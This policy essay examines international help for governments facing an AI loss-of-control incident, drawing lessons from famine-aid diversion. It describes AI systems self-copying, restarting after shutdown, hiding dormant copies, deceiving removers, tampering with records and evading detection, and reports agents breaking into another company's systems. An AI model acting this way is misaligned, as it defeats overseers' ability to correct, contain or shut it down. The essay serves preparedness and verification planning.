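*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the response to such an incident into two steps. Containment stops the system from spreading by cutting off what it runs on, such as data centres, networks and power. Neutralisation removes the system, including any dormant copies, before anyone lifts the containment measures.

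A mild version of the problem has already happened. In July 2026, AI agents that the American developer OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body of 40 experts, wrote in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that a local failure could spread across national borders. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that the next one could be stopped.

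### What states have agreed so far

No public agreement seems to provide for this kind of help. The closest is the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which nine governments and nine AI companies signed in Paris on 9 November 2026. The developers committed to mechanisms for shutting down the models they control, and all the signatories committed to sharing information and early warnings. Beyond that, the signatories recognised only the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". France, Japan and the United Kingdom signed, but the United States and China did not.

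The United States and China agreed in September to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold talks in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted each country to be able to alert the other quickly if one of its own models was involved in a serious incident. Neither government's public statements covered who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A warning is useful, but neither government has publicly promised any other help.

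Researchers have proposed going further, but mainly on international coordination and domestic preparation. Their proposals cover much less of what one state would give another and on what terms. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) recommends drafting treaties in advance, so that states can adopt them quickly in a crisis, and giving national AI institutes formal powers to respond. Its publisher, the British policy institute Chatham House, also suggests that a UN office could write protocols for cross-border AI incidents, which would not need consensus between states. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) calls for more international coordination. An earlier proposal, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), concerned the US government's own readiness.

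*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes two ways for a group of states to share the benefits of a model they have trained together. The group could give users access over the internet, or transfer the model to a licensed organisation in each member state. The proposal was for ordinary times, but anyone providing containment assistance in an emergency would face the same choice.

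Nobody has settled what counts as an emergency either. The UN panel considers control lost when people cannot reliably steer an autonomous AI system, limit what it does or shut it down. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report required "no clear path to regaining control". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) pointed out that this left unclear whether cases counted if regaining control was possible but very costly. The report's 2026 edition, which Gruetzemacher quotes, includes cases where regaining control is "extremely costly". The July breach may have met the panel's definition while it was going on, but probably not the report's.

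Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Donors to Ethiopia lost months in 1984 because they doubted that the need was real, and a vague threshold would lead to the same dispute. It would also let a government falsely claim an emergency to get advanced tools.

### Six kinds of help

The table compares six kinds of help. Its entries are inferences from how each kind works, since nobody seems to have tested them in a real emergency.

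| Kind of help | Military use it could serve | Could the helper see that use? | Could the helper withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert teams** | Training the recipient's cyber forces, or protecting a site from attack | Only where officials let the team go | The people can leave, but what they taught remains |
| **Warnings with technical detail** | Attacking anyone else who has the same weakness | No | No |
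| **Detection tools** | Catching foreign spies or dissidents, or testing attack software until it goes unnoticed | Rarely, if they run on the recipient's machines | Updates can stop, but the existing tool keeps working |
| **Hosted access to a defensive model** | Finding weaknesses in other countries' systems | Partly, from the requests | Yes, apart from answers already given |
| **Model weights** | Anything the model can do, possibly with its safeguards removed | No | No |
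| **Computing hardware** | Training or running military AI | Its location perhaps, but hardly what it is running | Only by collecting it, unless it stays in the helper's own building |

A defensive model is an AI model that is good at finding and repairing weaknesses in software. With hosted access, the model runs on the provider's computers, and the recipient sends it requests over a network. The provider therefore has its own record of every request, which is the kind of evidence WFP never had in North Korea. But the record may not reveal misuse, because a request to find flaws in power-station software looks the same whether the station is at home or in a neighbouring country.

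Companies already limit hosted access. When OpenAI announced its Astra model in September 2026, it said only trusted testers would get the model's most powerful cyber capabilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A helper could likewise give a foreign government limited access at first and widen it step by step.

Weights are the files that make up a trained model. They would be more useful than hosted access in some emergencies, because the recipient could run the model without a network connection and adapt it to its own systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the same advantages for openly released weights, which groups with fewer resources can study and build on. But a recipient could keep the files permanently and remove the safeguards, a danger the signatories in Paris acknowledged. *The Open-Weight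 Paradox* (2026) compares open weights to encryption rather than centrifuges, because anyone can distribute them instantly, and argues for controlling hardware instead.

Of the six, hardware is the most like grain, because someone can count it and each piece can only be in one place at a time. But even a country that makes advanced chips may not know where they are. The Future Society, a policy organisation, says that no US agency can verify the location of the most powerful AI chips or what is running on them.

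In principle, a helper could check a chip's location by timing its replies. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip with its own secret key answers a trusted server within 2 milliseconds, it can be at most 200 kilometres away, since the signal had to travel there and back. This would reveal that a chip had been moved to another continent, but not that the army was using it in the building next door.

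A government would probably accept expert teams more readily than permanent monitors, but the teams' presence alone could help it militarily. In Tigray, foreign relief workers made garrison towns harder for the rebels to attack. Foreign engineers would give similar protection to a data centre that also did military work.

Any of these kinds of help could also free the government's own resources. If a foreign provider does work for which the government would have used 2,000 of its own chips, the government can use those chips for military purposes, and the provider's records will show nothing wrong. Fungibility is likely to be a bigger problem here than it was in rural Ethiopia, because a government would spend heavily to save its own data centre even if it might let villagers starve.

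### A warning about broken cryptography

Warnings can be difficult to give, even though they look like the easiest and safest form of help. An example is the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published with OpenAI on 5 December 2026. While testing unreleased models, the two AI companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries.

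Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and another on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither finding affected any system in use, so attackers could not immediately exploit the details, whereas December's findings concerned cryptography that people were relying on.

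The December warning was still useful because a replacement already existed. The companies urged everyone to move to post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. A bank can make that change without knowing how an attacker would break its old encryption. A government facing an uncontrolled AI system may have no such replacement. It might need to know exactly how the system was getting into its machines, and an attacker could use the same information to break in.

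Even a warning without details informs attackers, who now know that the underlying mathematics has weaknesses and that AI can find them. Anthropic and OpenAI knew about the problem before almost anyone else, but still expected to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Slower organisations will presumably be exposed for longer.

Withholding the details also reverses the verification problem from the famines, because here the recipient cannot check the helper's account. The helper could prove that it had an attack without revealing the method by reading new messages encrypted by the recipient, enough of them to make luck an implausible explanation. This works only if the helper can carry out the whole attack. A method that makes an attack a thousand times faster, but still too slow to finish, could not be demonstrated this way. The companies did not disclose which kind of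 method they had found.

Foreign governments may also worry about who learned of the weaknesses first. The statement mentions an early report only to the United States government. In theory, a government with advance knowledge could read other countries' messages until they changed their encryption. The statement contains no evidence that the United States did this, and its public call on 2 December for a rapid switch would shorten any such advantage. But other governments cannot check, and a rival may assume that the United States exploited its advance knowledge and would do so again before future warnings.

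### A data centre asks for help

Suppose a government reports that an AI system in a state-owned data centre has stopped obeying its operators. The system has copied itself to other machines and restarts whenever staff shut it down. Hospitals, universities and the army all use the data centre. The government is fighting rebels in one province and is on bad terms with a neighbouring country. It asks a richer state for a team of experts, the weights of a defensive model and 2,000 chips to replace machines it has had to switch off.

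This case is invented, and the ways of capturing the help are inferences from the famine cases unless they name a source.

The government could begin by exaggerating how far the system has spread. It might be out of control in one hall of the data centre while officials report that it has reached all ten and ask for ten times as many chips. The experts would struggle to correct this if officials decided which halls they could enter. As in North Korea, a visit to a hall chosen by officials would be informative only if it revealed a problem.

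Once it had the weights, the government could use the defensive model against its neighbour. Its officials might say, perhaps truthfully, that they were tracing escaped copies of the AI system. Gruetzemacher writes that dealing with a system entrenched around the world would require either coordinating with other countries or violating their sovereignty. An operation to find a copy in the neighbour's power grid could look exactly like preparation for an attack on the grid, and could serve both purposes.

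A government could also use containment assistance against the rebel province. Gruetzemacher's measures for serious incidents include shutting down networks and denying access to computing. The government could announce that the system had reached the province and cut the province's communications just before an offensive. It could use the helper's tools exactly as the agreement allowed, so an audit would find none missing. This would be capture without diversion, like the resettlement that the Derg presented as famine relief.

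The helper and the government may also disagree about how the emergency should end. The helper would want every copy of the dangerous system erased, but the government may have spent heavily on the system and want it back under control. The government could use the help to contain the system, keep a copy in a disconnected military facility and report that neutralisation was complete.

### Five terms for the helper

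The famine cases suggest five terms that would make this help harder for recipient governments to divert. None has been tried in an AI emergency of this kind, so the case for each is inferred from evidence on food and fuel aid.

The helper could offer hosted access to the model and computing time in its own data centres instead of sending weights or chips. It would then have a record of how the government used them and could cut off access after a breach. A donor could do neither once it had handed over grain in port.

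The most practical objection is that containment may mean disconnecting the data centre from the internet, which would also cut it off from the hosted model. The helper could instead bring in a sealed computer containing the weights, guard it and take it home afterwards. It could design the computer to erase the weights if anyone opened it or if the helper stopped renewing its key. That would reduce the risk, but a government could still seize the computer, just as the Ethiopian army commandeered relief trucks.

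The government would also risk exposing secrets, because to get useful answers it would have to send a foreign provider detailed information about its own systems, perhaps including the army's. It might also fear that the helper would switch off the service during an unrelated dispute, as the United States cancelled its food offer to North Korea over a rocket launch. The helper could promise access for a fixed period, say 30 days, unless an agreed third party found a breach. This would make the service more reliable but weaken the helper's control over it.

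**Access agreed beforehand.** The United States committed itself to Food for the North before it had settled the terms, and the Ethiopian government largely set them. In an AI emergency there would be much less time to negotiate. If the number of affected machines doubles every six hours, then:

Machines affected after a delay = machines affected now × 2^(hours of delay ÷ 6)

Ten machines would become 160 after a day and about 41,000 after three days. The doubling time is invented, and growth would slow as the system ran out of machines it could reach. But the calculation shows why a delay of a few days, which would be very short for food aid, could make help useless. Even companies can be slow to respond to their own systems. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent the Hugging Face breach.

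*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in the United States in which participants worked through an imaginary robot insurgency. They concluded that they needed to have a detailed response plan and the ability to analyse AI systems quickly in place before the crisis began. This supports early preparation, although the exercise could not test whether these measures would help.

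Sovereignty is the main obstacle. Few governments will readily give foreigners the right to enter a data centre because of an emergency that may never come. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rivalry between the United States and China currently makes enforceable agreements politically untenable for both. They think a crisis might change this, but an agreement reached during one would come too late for the first country that needed it.

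A more modest approach would be to attach emergency terms to something governments already want. A company selling chips or cloud computing could require buyers to agree in advance to certain checks if they asked for emergency help. North Korea probably opened additional counties to WFP more because it expected food than because WFP threatened to withhold it, so an offer made before an emergency may work better than a demand made during one. This approach would not help with countries that make their own chips and models.

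The helper's team should pick the servers it inspects at random, as WFP wanted to do with kindergartens, so that officials cannot steer it away from what they are hiding. Random selection is less useful for software, because officials might move a program to another server in seconds, whereas they could not refill every kindergarten in a county overnight. The team would have to stop programs from moving during the inspection or watch the whole building at once.

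For AI containment assistance, the oil meters in North Korea are a better model than the visits to kindergartens. A large data centre draws its power and sends its data through a limited number of cables. Sealed recorders on those cables could show whether halls that were supposed to be switched off were still using electricity, or whether a supposedly disconnected network was still sending data. The recorders would need to be installed before the emergency to provide earlier readings for comparison, which KEDO needed to recognise suspicious oil consumption. Like the oil meters, they would measure only quantities, so a power reading could not distinguish medical research from weapons research.

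The objection that inspectors might be spies is stronger for AI containment than it was for food aid. Anyone skilled enough to find a hidden AI system could also find military secrets, and would have to look in the same places. North Korea limited the number of Korean speakers even among food monitors, who could learn far less than AI inspectors could. Inspectors from a third country might be more acceptable, and power recorders would reveal less than a search of the servers. The helper would also risk exposing its own secrets, because its detection tools would show the government what the helper could and could not detect.

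Wilkinson and colleagues say that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential weights and training processes. If so, checks there would have to rely mainly on power, network traffic and hardware. IFP, an American policy institute, recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes jointly build the technical capacity for them. Its recommendations address risks from AI systems that do AI research, but the same measures could be useful in an emergency.

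Helpers could release AI containment assistance in stages. The United States shipped only part of the food it had promised North Korea in 2008, which limited its loss when the programme collapsed. But an AI system could spread while the helper waited to see how the government behaved, and the government might behave well only until it received what it really wanted.

The helper could reduce the first problem by dividing its help by reach. It could immediately provide everything needed to secure the data centre, including full use of the hosted model on the building's own machines, but withhold abilities that reach other networks until the helper's own records showed that the system had spread there. The neighbouring country would then have to agree before anyone searched its machines. This would slow the pursuit of escaped copies, so it is a poor choice if most of the danger is already outside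 the building.

A second route is to provide aid without the government's consent, as the cross-border operation in Ethiopia did. In AI containment, this would mean helping those outside the data centre. Network operators abroad could block the data centre's traffic, cloud companies could search their own machines for copies of the system, and the helper could give the neighbouring country the means to protect itself.

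This would also give the helper a better threat than refusing to help, because the helper could carry it out and still protect people if the government rejected reasonable terms. The United States could have done this by feeding rebel-held Tigray. But the second route may not stop a system inside the country. Blocking a country's traffic could also cut off hospitals and banks, and the government might see it as an attack. The safest version is to help the neighbour defend its own machines, which doesn't require consent from the government of the country where the trouble began.

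### Where the analogy fails

When soldiers eat donated grain, less is left for everyone else, but a recipient government can copy a model's weights to its army's cyber unit without taking them from the defenders they were meant for. A stock count, the simplest check in food aid, would therefore not reveal the diversion.

Accepting small losses, which makes sense for food aid, would be dangerous in AI containment assistance. If officials divert 5 per cent of a grain shipment, the other 95 per cent can still feed people, and a donor may reasonably accept the loss. But anyone who obtains one leaked copy of a model's weights has the whole model, so a helper cannot treat even a small leak of software or technical detail as a normal part of the operation. Chips and computing time on the helper's own machines are exceptions because both are in limited supply.

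Refusing to help may also endanger the helper. When a donor refused food to Ethiopia, Ethiopians bore the consequences, but if a helper refuses to contain a spreading AI system, the system may reach the helper's own hospitals and power stations. Suppose refusing adds 10 percentage points to the chance of 500 billion dollars of damage at home, for an expected cost of 50 billion dollars. If the helper expects capture of its help to cost it 20 billion dollars, it will do better by helping, even on bad terms. A recipient government that can make the same calculation has little reason to believe a threat to refuse.

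The helper can still credibly refuse particular kinds of help. It could withhold model weights from the government and offer hosted access instead, since that access protects both of them. It could also prepare its own defences in advance, because a less exposed helper can bargain harder.

A government that feels threatened by an AI system may accept inspections that it would normally reject. The Derg could ignore starvation in the north for months, but few governments would ignore a system that was disabling their own computers. A government has less reason to accept inspections if the system mainly threatens other countries, or if officials believe they can contain it and keep it.

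Finally, an AI system, unlike grain, might interfere with the people monitoring it. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system might hide dormant copies or deceive the people trying to remove it. It might alter the data centre's records, leading honest officials to give the helper false information. It might also learn from the helper's tools how to avoid detection. Verification would therefore need evidence that neither the government nor the AI system could alter, which is another reason to use separate recorders on the cables rather than reports from the data centre's own computers.
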